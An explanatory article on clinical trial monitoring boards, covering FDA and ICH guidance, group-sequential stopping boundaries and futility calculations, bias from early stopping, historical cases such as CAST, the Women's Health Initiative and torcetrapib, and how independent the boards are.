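The FDA had not finalised its 2024 draft by August 2026. It says on the document's web page that the draft is "not final nor is it in effect", so the 2006 guidance still stands. Neither version is binding, except where it cites an existing law or regulation.

| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which trials? | Mainly those that compare deaths or serious illness; rarely early-stage trials | Notes wider use, including some early-stage trials and boards that oversee several trials of one product |
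| Charter | Describes what charters normally contain | Every board should have one, with a minimum set of contents |
| Efficacy data | The board should know which group had which treatment, so that it can weigh risks and benefits | Sponsors should plan to supply enough data to weigh benefits, even in safety reviews |
| Who prepares the interim report? | Preferably an outsider, but the trial's main statistician can do it with safeguards | Usually an independent statistician with no role in changing the trial |

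According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, the device makers' association AdvaMed complained that the FDA had written the draft mainly with drugs in mind and had overlooked trials without a control group. The second complaint is not quite fair, because the FDA mentions in the draft that a board can be useful in such trials.

Many countries also follow E6(R3), a clinical trial guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Under this guideline, a sponsor may set up a monitoring board to review a trial's progress, safety and efficacy at intervals. As in the United States, the board recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The ICH has since adopted an annex for trials that collect data from a wider range of sources, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress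 on other guidelines*.

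## How do stopping rules work?

Statisticians set a monitoring board's stopping boundary higher than the threshold for a single analysis because the board examines the data repeatedly. They use several kinds of boundary, and the same data on deaths can cross one but not another.

### The z statistic and false positives

Suppose the heart-tablet trial has five equally spaced looks, the first when 200 patients in each group have finished their follow-up and the last when all 1,000 have. The sponsor hopes the tablet will cut deaths from 15% to 10%.

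At each look, the statistician divides the difference between the two death rates by its standard error, which measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. The result is the z statistic. As more patients finish, the standard error shrinks, so the same difference in death rates produces a larger z.

If the tablet has no effect, a single look will give a z between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials, as *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains. Researchers who analyse a trial only once therefore usually treat a z outside that range as statistically significant. They accept that 5% of trials of drugs with no effect will give a significant result, half of them in the drug's favour and half against it. This 5% is the false positive rate, also called the type I error rate or alpha. Instead of z, papers often report a p-value,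 which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

### Why repeated looks mislead

If the board used 1.96 at all five looks and stopped the first time z passed it, a useless tablet would have about a 14% chance of producing a significant result. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations of the same problem in online experiments, where the false positive rate rose above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. If a board kept looking indefinitely, it would eventually see a z beyond 1.96 for any useless drug.

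Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a simulated trial in which 30% of patients recover whichever treatment they get. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a gap of 11 percentage points with a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but in the larger groups this was only 4.5 percentage points, and the p-value was 0.212. A board using the usual 0.05 threshold could have stopped the trial early and wrongly concluded that one treatment was better.

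### Three boundaries

The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among all the looks in the trial. The three best-known boundaries divide it differently, and the table gives the z each one requires in the heart trial. The figure in brackets is the approximate lead in deaths that would produce that z if one patient in eight dies overall.

| Look | Patients per group | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
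|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.41 (16) | 4.56 (30) | 3.29 (22) |
| 2 | 400 | 2.41 (23) | 3.23 (30) | 3.29 (31) |
| 3 | 600 | 2.41 (28) | 2.63 (30) | 3.29 (38) |
| 4 | 800 | 2.41 (32) | 2.28 (30) | 3.29 (44) |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.41 (36) | 2.04 (30) | 1.96 (29) |

The Pocock boundary requires the same z-score at every look. With five looks, that is 2.41, or a p-value of about 0.016. This gives the board a realistic chance of stopping early if the drug works well, but it also makes the final test harder to pass. A final z-score of 2.2 would have been significant if nobody had looked early, but it fails under Pocock's rule.

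The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. Its value at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k). *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that, under this formula, the trial stops when the estimated effect, multiplied by the amount of information collected, passes a fixed value. In the heart trial, this means a lead of roughly 30 deaths at every look. Such a lead is almost impossible by the first look, when only about 50 people have died. The early looks raise the final threshold only slightly above the usual 1.96, but the board will rarely be able to stop the trial in its first half.

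The Haybittle-Peto rule requires a p-value below 0.001 at every interim look and the ordinary 0.05 at the end. It is easy to remember and doesn't need to be recalculated if the number of looks changes. The total false positive rate is slightly above 5%. The rule's weakness is that its interim threshold stays just as strict late in the trial. At the fourth look it requires a lead of about 44 deaths, while O'Brien-Fleming requires 30.

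A stricter final test also means that a trial needs more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that a Pocock design would have needed 838 patients, compared with 702 for an O'Brien-Fleming design. At the second look, the treatment was doing only slightly better than its comparator. The Pocock design would have stopped the trial for futility at that point, while the O'Brien-Fleming design would have continued it.

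### Alpha spending

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries were designed for a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which real trials often fail to keep to. A board may plan to meet when 40% of the results are in and find that by the meeting date the figure is 46%. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a method that copes with this. Instead of fixing the thresholds, the planners fix a function α(t), which gives the share of the false positive allowance that the trial may have used up by the time a fraction t of its information is in. The most common version behaves like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary:

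α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z<sub>α/2</sub> / √t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a z produced by luck alone falls below x, and α is the total false positive rate allowed in one direction. A trial with a 5% false positive rate allows 2.5% for benefit and 2.5% for harm, so α is 0.025 and z<sub>α/2</sub> is 2.24. At the second look, t is 0.4 and the formula gives 2 − 2Φ(3.54), or about 0.0004, so the trial may have used about 0.04% in each direction by that point. A Pocock-like alternative, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), would allow 1.3%.

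| Information so far | O'Brien-Fleming-like: total spent, both directions | Pocock-like: total spent, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At each meeting, the statistician calculates how much the allowed false-positive risk has grown since the last one. Software then finds the z-score threshold that a useless drug would have exactly that chance of crossing for the first time at this meeting. If the meeting takes place at 46% of the information instead of 40%, the statistician puts 0.46 into the formula, and the total false-positive risk across all meetings is still 5%.

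The method is less simple, and few doctors on a board could check the calculation themselves. It also assumes that the board doesn't choose its meeting dates based on the results. If a board added an extra look at the data because z was approaching the boundary, the false positive rate would rise somewhat above 5%.

### The heart trial at its second look

At the second look, 400 patients in each group have finished their follow-up. Sixty have died in one group and 40 in the other, which is 15% against 10%. Overall, 12.5% have died, so the calculation is:

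- standard error = √(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.0234
- z = (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.0234 = 2.14

This z-score exceeds 1.96, so a board that ignored the problem of repeated looks at the data would call the result significant. It falls short of Pocock's threshold of 2.41 and well short of O'Brien-Fleming's 3.23. With 100 deaths, the split would have to be 62 to 38 to cross Pocock's threshold and 66 to 34 to cross O'Brien-Fleming's.

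Suppose the 40 deaths are among patients taking the dummy tablet, so the drug is ahead. A board would normally continue the trial, even though the gap is exactly what the sponsor hoped for. If it stopped now and the lead was partly luck, doctors might give a weak or useless drug to many patients for years, and another trial against a dummy tablet might be hard to organise. The board would also have side-effect data from only 400 people taking the drug.

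Continuing a trial can also harm patients. If the tablet really cuts deaths from 15% to 10%, about ten of every further 200 patients on the dummy tablet will die for lack of the drug. If the death rates stay the same, z would be 2.62 at the third look, enough to stop under Pocock but just short of O'Brien-Fleming's 2.63. An O'Brien-Fleming trial would stop at the fourth look, with a z of 3.02. In this case, the stricter boundary gives better protection against an early false positive, but about ten more patients die.

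If the 60 deaths are on the tablet instead, the z is the same size, but a board usually needs less proof of harm than of benefit. Doctors aren't waiting for the tablet, and patients outside the trial lose nothing if it turns out to be useless rather than harmful. To show a significant benefit at the end, the tablet would have to turn a deficit of 20 deaths into a lead of 30 over the remaining 600 patients in each group. Even if it worked as well as the sponsor hoped from now on, the chance of that would be only about 4%. Many boards would recommend stopping.

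### Lower thresholds for harm

Some trials have rules that require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The agreed limit on how often a benefit rule may stop a trial by mistake is 5%, but there is no agreed limit for harm rules.

*Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (Mütze and Friede, 2020) proposed a simple harm rule for trials that were enrolling patients quickly and whose boards might have to meet every week. At each look, the statistician compares the rate of deaths, or of deaths and cases needing a ventilator, in the two groups. The rule indicates stopping if the treated group is doing worse at a fixed one-sided significance level of 0.025 or 0.05, with no correction for repeated looks. Those levels correspond to z values of about 1.96 and 1.64, so the heart tablet, behind by 2.14, would cross both.

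Mütze and Friede deliberately leave out the correction, noting that ordinary group-sequential boundaries have little chance of detecting real harm early in a trial. To measure how often their rule raises false alarms, they simulated trials of 500 and 1,000 patients who joined over eight weeks and were each followed for four weeks. When the treatment was harmless, checking the data weekly produced a false signal of harm in about 10% of trials at the stricter level and about 20% at the looser one. Mathematically, the rule is a Pocock boundary with a higher false positive rate.

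The one-in-five chance of abandoning a harmless treatment, which sounds high, especially in a pandemic with few treatments, applies to a treatment that has no effect on the outcome being monitored. A treatment that prevented deaths would trigger the rule less often. The rule is also non-binding, so a board can continue the trial if the rest of the data are reassuring.

The choice of outcome also matters. A deadly drug can appear to reduce the need for ventilators because some patients die before they need one. Counting deaths and ventilation together avoids this mistake.

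A lower threshold for evidence of harm isn't always right. FDA advises in its 2006 guidance that a board may need stronger evidence when the drug also appears to be working, because the board then has to weigh the harm against the benefit.

### Calculating futility

A trial can also be heading nowhere, with no sign of harm and little sign of benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. With t as the fraction of information collected and b as the final boundary, the formula is:

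conditional power = 1 − Φ( (b − z√t − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t) )

The term θ is the z that the whole trial would produce on average if the assumption were true. The calculation is easier to follow by counting deaths. Suppose that at the third look, with 600 patients in each group, 71 have died on the tablet and 79 on the placebo. That is eight fewer deaths on the tablet. Reaching the final O'Brien-Fleming boundary takes a difference of about 30, so the difference must grow by about 22 among the last 400 patients in each group.

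| Assumption about the remaining patients | Expected gain | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet works as well as the sponsor hoped | 20 deaths | about 40% |
| The trend so far continues | 5 deaths | about 4% |
| The tablet has no effect | none | just under 1% |

Ciolino and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the usual threshold below which a trial counts as futile. This trial should continue if the board assumes the effect the sponsor originally hoped for, but stop if it assumes the current trend. The planners have to choose the assumption in advance, or the board could pick whichever one supports the decision it prefers. Predictive power, a Bayesian alternative, averages over many possible effects, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data.

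Other trials use a futility boundary, which works like a benefit boundary in reverse. In the SHINE stroke trial, the board would consider stopping if the p-value was at or above a preset threshold, which fell from 0.949 at the first look to 0.293 at the fourth.

Stopping a trial for futility cannot produce a false positive, because the trial ends without a claim of benefit, but it can produce a false negative. A drug that helps one group of patients and harms another may show no effect overall, and ending the trial early reduces the chance of detecting the difference between the groups. For this reason, Ciolino and colleagues recommend non-binding futility rules.

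### Why boundaries leave room for judgment

A benefit boundary usually covers one outcome in one trial. It does not account for late or unreliable data from several hospitals, or for another trial that has just reported the opposite result. FDA calls boundaries "useful guidelines" and expects sponsors to direct their boards to use their own judgment when other data complicate the decision. ICH's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) also allows for such judgment. In it, ICH asks planners to describe the expected rule in advance, but generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the board departs from the rule after weighing benefits and risks.

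In practice, the benefit boundary is a minimum standard of proof for stopping a trial early because a drug works. If a board stops for benefit before z reaches the boundary, the 5% limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed, and FDA warns that the results may be hard to interpret. A board can continue after z crosses the boundary without raising the false positive rate, because it is passing up a chance to declare success.

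### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

A boundary limits how often a useless drug will appear to work, but it doesn't ensure that the estimated benefit of a working drug is accurate. Suppose many identical trials test a tablet that really cuts deaths by a third. The trials that cross a boundary early will mostly be those in which luck made the tablet look better than it is.

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this exaggeration in real research. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times the figure in the others. If the other trials showed that a drug cut deaths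 by 20%, a typical stopped trial would show a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no significant benefit.

The gap was widest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events (deaths or other outcomes the trial counted). After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, using a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap.

Many statisticians rejected the comparison. A trial is in the stopped group because its results looked unusually good, so the two groups would differ even if every trial had used an unbiased method. Leaving the stopped trials out of the comparison group also removes some of its best results and makes the gap look wider. Bassler and colleagues had run a second analysis with the stopped trials included, and the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85, a much smaller but still substantial exaggeration.

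The statisticians also argued that the errors cancel out across all trials, because trials that could have stopped but didn't tend to underestimate the benefit. Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, illustrate this with a simple design. A useless drug goes through many trials, each of which stops halfway if the drug is ahead. Suppose the trials that stop overestimate its benefit by four points on average. The others are four points too low at halfway, but their second halves are unbiased, so they finish two points too low. They also have twice as many patients as the trials that stopped. A reviewer who pools all the trials, weighting each by its size, gets an average error of zero.

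GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has advised reviewers to repeat their analysis without the trials that stopped early for benefit, and to trust the second result more if the two differ. Law and colleagues cite earlier work by the statisticians Schou and Marschner, who found that leaving those trials out introduces a "substantial" bias of its own. Schou and Marschner have the better argument, at least if all the trials are published.

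A doctor who has only the stopped trial to go on has no other trials to offset its error. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, estimated that error by simulating a million trials in which they knew each drug's true effect. Half the drugs did nothing, a few were harmful, and most of the rest helped modestly. Among trials that crossed an O'Brien-Fleming boundary halfway through, the median apparent reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. The stopped trials often got the size of the effect badly wrong, but they seldom got its direction wrong, since fewer than 1% had tested a harmful drug.

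Some of this exaggeration isn't caused by stopping early, because any trial that people notice for its significant result is likely to have had some good luck. When Liu and Garrison simulated similar trials that ran to their planned end, the significant ones still overstated the reduction in risk by about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for those that stopped early. In very large trials that stopped early, the figure was only about 2. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion by the statisticians Freidlin and Korn that if a trial has a well-designed monitoring plan, stopping once at least half the information is in has a negligible effect on the estimate. The typical trials in the simulation had also reached halfway, but with a median of only 72 events, so the number of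 events probably matters more than the fraction of the trial completed.

Statisticians can correct an estimate for early stopping, but they don't agree on the best method. Asikanius and colleagues say that most trial reports give the uncorrected estimate. Some corrections are so large that a trial that stopped because the drug worked ends up with an estimate showing no benefit.

Making the stopping boundary stricter, from a z of 2 to a z of 3, barely reduced the exaggeration in the simulation, because a trial needs even more luck to clear a higher threshold early. Having more events did reduce it, and Liu and Garrison found that trials needed about 250 to keep the overstatement below 5 percentage points. The heart trial would reach 250 deaths only at its planned end. If the board stopped it at the fourth look, with 200 deaths, the estimate would probably be somewhat too favourable. Waiting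 for a more accurate estimate would put another 200 patients on the dummy tablet, and if the drug works as well as it seems to, about ten of them would die as a result.

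## What happened when monitoring boards called for a stop?

In the best-known cases, sponsors followed a monitoring board's advice to stop a trial, sometimes within a day. The boards had more trouble deciding when to give that advice than getting sponsors to follow it.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats die at about four times the rate of other survivors. In the 1980s, doctors began prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppress these beats very well. Most assumed that fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test that assumption with these two drugs and a third, moricizine. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes what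 the trial's board saw at each meeting.

The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and accepted only people whose premature heartbeats fell by at least 80% when they tried one of the drugs. They designed the main statistical test to detect only a benefit. In March 1987, before the first patient joined, the board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm. Members did not expect to need this boundary, and they called it advisory because they did not want to be bound by it.

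The board saw its first results in September 1988. Three patients had died suddenly in a group labelled Drug X and 19 in a group of about the same size labelled Drug Y. Members had chosen not to know which group was taking the placebo, and although they could ask at any time, they did not. The board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months, because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the planners expected and the trial was meant to study long-term use.

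Drug Y was the real treatment, and its 19 deaths against 3 in the other group were enough to cross the boundary for harm. But hospitals had been slow to report deaths. A later count for the same period found 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the board had stopped the trial in September, it would then have seen its evidence weaken. They conclude that trials need fast reporting from the start. The episode also supports the FDA's view that boards should know which group is which. Members who knew that the 19 patients who died had been taking the drugs might have asked for the missing reports in September rather than the following March.

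In late January 1989, the centre handling the trial's data told NHLBI, the trial's sponsor, that the gap had widened. NHLBI staff saw unblinded figures on 13 February and alerted the board's chair. In a conference call on 2 March, the board learned which treatment each group was receiving. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths, then met in mid-April. Current FDA advice is meant to prevent sponsors from learning results before their boards do, but in this case NHLBI's knowledge of the results led it to involve the board six weeks early.

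By April, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial had recorded only about 15% of the expected events when the board advised NHLBI to drop both drugs. Although the original plan was to judge all three drugs together, the board advised keeping moricizine, for which there were few data and a slight trend in the drug's favour.

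NHLBI accepted the advice, told the investigators the next day, and soon told the public, before any journal had published the results. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the drugs. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes frightened patients calling doctors who knew no more than the newspapers had reported. The Ohio State Medical Association drafted an emergency resolution asking agencies to educate doctors first. Maloney reports the agencies' view that telling doctors first would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths. The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to reserve the drugs for immediately life-threatening rhythm disorders.

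The trial continued with moricizine alone, and investigators now gave some patients a placebo for the first two weeks. Until then, every patient had taken a drug during the opening weeks, so nobody could tell whether it had caused the deaths in that period. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly in those two weeks on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The difference did not cross the boundary for harm, and the board voted to wait three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had dropped below 10%, and the board then called for a stop. The wait produced firmer evidence against moricizine, but patients kept starting the drug in the meantime.

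### Hormones after menopause

The Women's Health Initiative, an NIH programme, tested another treatment already in common use. Between 1993 and 1998, its investigators assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a placebo or a combination of the hormones oestrogen and progestin, planning to treat them for an average of 8.5 years. Earlier research had suggested that hormones protect the heart, but the monitoring board soon saw signs that they harmed it. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* that the board then "spent several years deliberating" over what to recommend.

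At first, the board recommended only that the women in the hormone trial be told, in 2000 and 2001, that the treatment was no longer likely to protect their hearts, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of a similar trial in Estonia. The trial continued because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. In July 2002 the difference in breast cancer passed its preset limit, and an index combining the main risks and benefits also indicated that the hormones did more harm than good. The board voted unanimously to recommend stopping, and NIH ended the treatment about three years early.

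Women taking the hormones had a 26% higher rate of breast cancer, with a confidence interval from no increase to 59%, according to *State of the evidence 2017*. That is about eight extra cases a year among 10,000 women. The added risk to any one woman was small, but the women in the trial were healthy and were taking the hormones to prevent disease, so even a small net harm was a good reason to stop the trial.

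NIH let a second trial continue, in which 10,739 women with prior hysterectomies took oestrogen alone or a placebo. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, NIH, not the board, ended that trial in February 2004. NIH acted because oestrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart. As the trial's sponsor, NIH was more cautious than the board, whose members had disagreed about whether to stop.

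The 2002 announcement led many women to give up hormone therapy, and some researchers think that doctors overreacted. *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* objects that the trial's participants started treatment an average of 12 years after menopause, and that the early rise in breast cancer was not statistically significant. Longer follow-up has answered the objection about significance. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a 28% increase in breast cancer for the combined hormones (confidence interval 11% to 48%) and a 21% decrease for oestrogen alone. The participants' late start is a reason for caution in applying the results to younger women, but it does not count against the decision to stop, because the board's duty was to the women in the trial, whose average age at entry was 63.

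### Torcetrapib

In both of these trials the sponsor was a government agency with nothing to sell. Pfizer had far more to lose with torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Its trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive was promoting torcetrapib to investors. On 2 December, the monitoring board told the company that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug that day.

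A difference of 31 deaths between the two groups, out of 133 in total, gives a z-score of about 2.7. That is below the 3.29 that the Haybittle-Peto rule requires to stop a trial early for benefit, so the board acted on weaker evidence of harm than many boards would want of benefit. Torcetrapib had raised HDL by roughly 70%, and encainide had suppressed premature heartbeats. Doctors could check these improvements in a single patient, but more people died on both drugs.

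Pfizer's quick decision shows that a company can follow advice that costs it a lot of money. But Pfizer probably had little to gain by refusing. The FDA was unlikely to approve the drug after those deaths, and every further death would have added to the company's legal liability.

### Two stops for futility

On 28 October 2026, the drug company Geron announced that it was ending IMpactMF, a trial of its drug imetelstat in myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. The trial had enrolled 327 patients since April 2021, all of whom had already tried a standard type of drug without lasting success. Two-thirds received imetelstat by drip every three weeks, and the rest received the best other treatment available. The main outcome was survival. Geron stopped the trial after the monitoring board advised that it was unlikely to show that patients lived longer on imetelstat. The board saw no new safety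 problems.

Outsiders cannot yet judge this advice. According to OncLive's *Phase 3 IMpactMF Trial Evaluating Imetelstat in R/R Myelofibrosis Is Discontinued* (2026), Geron has released no efficacy results and did not say whether the advice followed a planned interim analysis. A negative result could also be hard to interpret, because patients in the comparison group whose disease got worse could switch to imetelstat if Geron approved. If many did, the two groups could have similar survival even if the drug works. Geron says it will analyse the data in detail and share the findings.

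Aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is the usual example of a futility stop that may have come too soon. Biogen was running two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients between them. In March 2019 it ended both on its monitoring board's advice, after a futility analysis of data collected up to December 2018. More patients had finished treatment by March, and when Biogen analysed the larger data set, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, while ENGAGE still showed no benefit. In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all.

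The futility calculation assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials, so the poor results in ENGAGE lowered the forecast for EMERGE. The planners had fixed this assumption in advance, but it fit the data poorly. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, against the view of most of its outside advisers, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

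It is still unclear whether stopping was a mistake. One positive trial and one negative trial of the same design could mean that the drug helps a little or that EMERGE's positive result was due to chance. Two complete trials would have provided better evidence, but many patients had not finished treatment when Biogen stopped the trials.

### A board that waited

The monitoring board for VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), has been criticized for letting the trial continue. The manufacturer, Merck, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, hoping to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the gut. In late 1999 the board noticed more deaths and heart problems among patients on rofecoxib. It let the trial run to its end a few months later, but asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of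 the heart data.

In the VIGOR trial, rofecoxib caused roughly half as many serious gut complications as naproxen, but several times as many patients on it had heart attacks. Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart rather than rofecoxib damaging it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial showed that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck took the drug off the market.

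An earlier stop would have spared some VIGOR patients a few months of treatment, but it would have done much less for the many more people who took rofecoxib over the next four years. The heart attack figures were public in 2000, and by then the decision to keep selling the drug lay with Merck and the regulators.

### A sponsor that went to court

A dispute over the BRAIN trial went to the High Court in London. The trial tested anatibant, a drug meant to reduce swelling after head injuries. The Swiss company Xytis sponsored it, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran it. They planned to enrol 400 patients, mainly to compare rates of serious complications. They set no formal stopping boundary because nobody could predict which kind of harm might appear. If the monitoring board judged that the drug was doing more harm than good, it was to show the unblinded results to the trial's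 steering committee, which could then act.

*The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009) reports that on 1 November 2007, after reviewing 140 patients, the monitoring board was worried enough to show the steering committee some of the results. The committee suspended recruitment until the board could review all 228 patients enrolled by then. A legal dispute between Xytis and the School delayed that review. Meanwhile, the High Court granted an injunction that barred the board and the steering committee from deciding on or recommending an end to the trial. Xytis also obtained the treatment codes from the company that had packed the drug and carried out three unblinded analyses of its own.

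In March 2008 the court dismissed all claims against the School and lifted the injunctions. The board saw the full data in June, seven months after it had raised the alarm, and advised that recruitment could restart, but it never did because Xytis withdrew the funding.

Serious complications had affected 26% of patients on anatibant and 19% of those on placebo. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small trial, so the results neither confirm the board's fears nor rule them out. Shakur and colleagues include the School's own staff, and Xytis might describe the dispute differently. But the court orders are a matter of record, and for several months the monitoring board could not give its advice. Recruitment stayed suspended during that time, so the dispute did not expose new patients to the drug.

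### How often do boards end trials?

These cases are famous because something went wrong. To find out why trials usually stop early, researchers have counted the reasons that sponsors give in public registries. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) found that, of the trials with posted results in the US government's registry, sponsors had ended 12% early. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* (Huo, Ai and colleagues, 2021) covers mainland China. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* (Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues, 2026) covers heart and circulation trials since 2000, and *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) covers German and Californian university hospitals.

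| | Trials ended early | Too few patients joined | Business or strategic decision | Benefit, harm or futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: trials with posted results | 905 | 39% | 9% | 21% |
| Huo and colleagues: drug trials in China | 312 | 11% | 27% | 29% |
| Rivera and colleagues: heart and circulation trials | 2,202 | 43% | 12% | 16% |
| Yerunkar and colleagues: university hospitals | 367 | 48% | Not counted separately | 15% |

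Outside China, the most common reason for stopping was that too few patients joined. The last column is an upper limit on the stops boards could have prompted, because a sponsor can also stop a trial for futility or harm without a board. Only Huo and colleagues counted boards' advice directly. Boards had recommended 11 of the 312 stops, mostly over serious safety concerns, while commercial or strategic decisions accounted for 84. That comparison makes boards look weaker than they are, because only 53 of the trials had a board and more than half had not enrolled any patients.

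The kind of evidence that boards review plays a larger part in early stopping in large, late-phase trials, where boards are most common. Among 524 such heart trials that ended early, Rivera and colleagues found that 23% stopped for futility and 21% on a sponsor's decision. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined documents from 42 trials and found that the sponsor could stop 23 of them for any reason.

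Sponsors write the short explanations in a registry for why a trial ended, and some are incomplete. Two-thirds of the heart trials that ended on a sponsor's decision had enrolled less than 80% of their target, so weak recruitment may have led to many of those decisions.

Machado, Mainoli and colleagues (2023), in *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that among children's trials that ended early, 15.7% of those with a board stopped because of data from the trial, compared with 7.3% of those without one. The boards may have caused part of the difference, but sponsors also tend to appoint them for larger and riskier trials, where the data are more likely to show a reason to stop.

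Published accounts overrepresent the dramatic cases. Williams and colleagues found journal articles for 46% of the trials that ended because of their own data, but for only 14% of those that ended for other reasons. Uneventful monitoring is reported even less often. In an earlier review of 648 children's trials, which Machado and colleagues cite, only 17% of the published reports gave any details about a board, interim analyses or early stopping. CAST and ILLUMINATE therefore show that a board can find a deadly effect that individual doctors would miss, but not how often boards find or miss such effects.

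Cases where a sponsor rejected its board's advice to stop are even harder to count. The registry records why a trial stopped, so a trial that continues against that advice looks like any other ongoing trial.

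## Who appoints and pays the boards, and how independent are they?

The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members of a monitoring board. An ethics review board often belongs to the university that wants the study to go ahead, or to a firm that the sponsor is paying. People still describe both kinds of board as independent, but a board's independence depends on at least five things:

- who chooses its members
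- who pays them
- whether it can get the information it needs without relying on the party it is checking
- whether that party can dismiss members, disband the board or sue
- whether members can take a concern to regulators or the public

A board can do well on one of these and badly on another. The heart trial's monitoring board would be almost alone in seeing deaths by treatment group, but the company selling the tablet would have picked its members. The ratings below are rough, and a board with a good charter or a scrupulous sponsor can do better.

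| | Monitoring board convened by a company | Monitoring board convened by a government agency | University ethics board | Commercial ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Weak: the sponsor picks the members | Fair: the agency picks them, but may also fund the trial | Weak: the university picks them, including at least one outsider | Weak: the sponsor picks the firm |
| Pay | Weak: the sponsor pays | Fair: the agency pays | Fair: most members are unpaid, but their employer gains from research | Weak: the firm lives on fees for reviews |
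| Information | Good: unblinded results, through a statistician the sponsor hires | Good: unblinded results | Fair: the full protocol, but generally no unblinded results | Fair: the same |
| Protection | Weak: depends on the contract | Fair: a company cannot dismiss members | Fair: officials cannot overturn a refusal, but many members work for them | Weak: the sponsor can take its business elsewhere |
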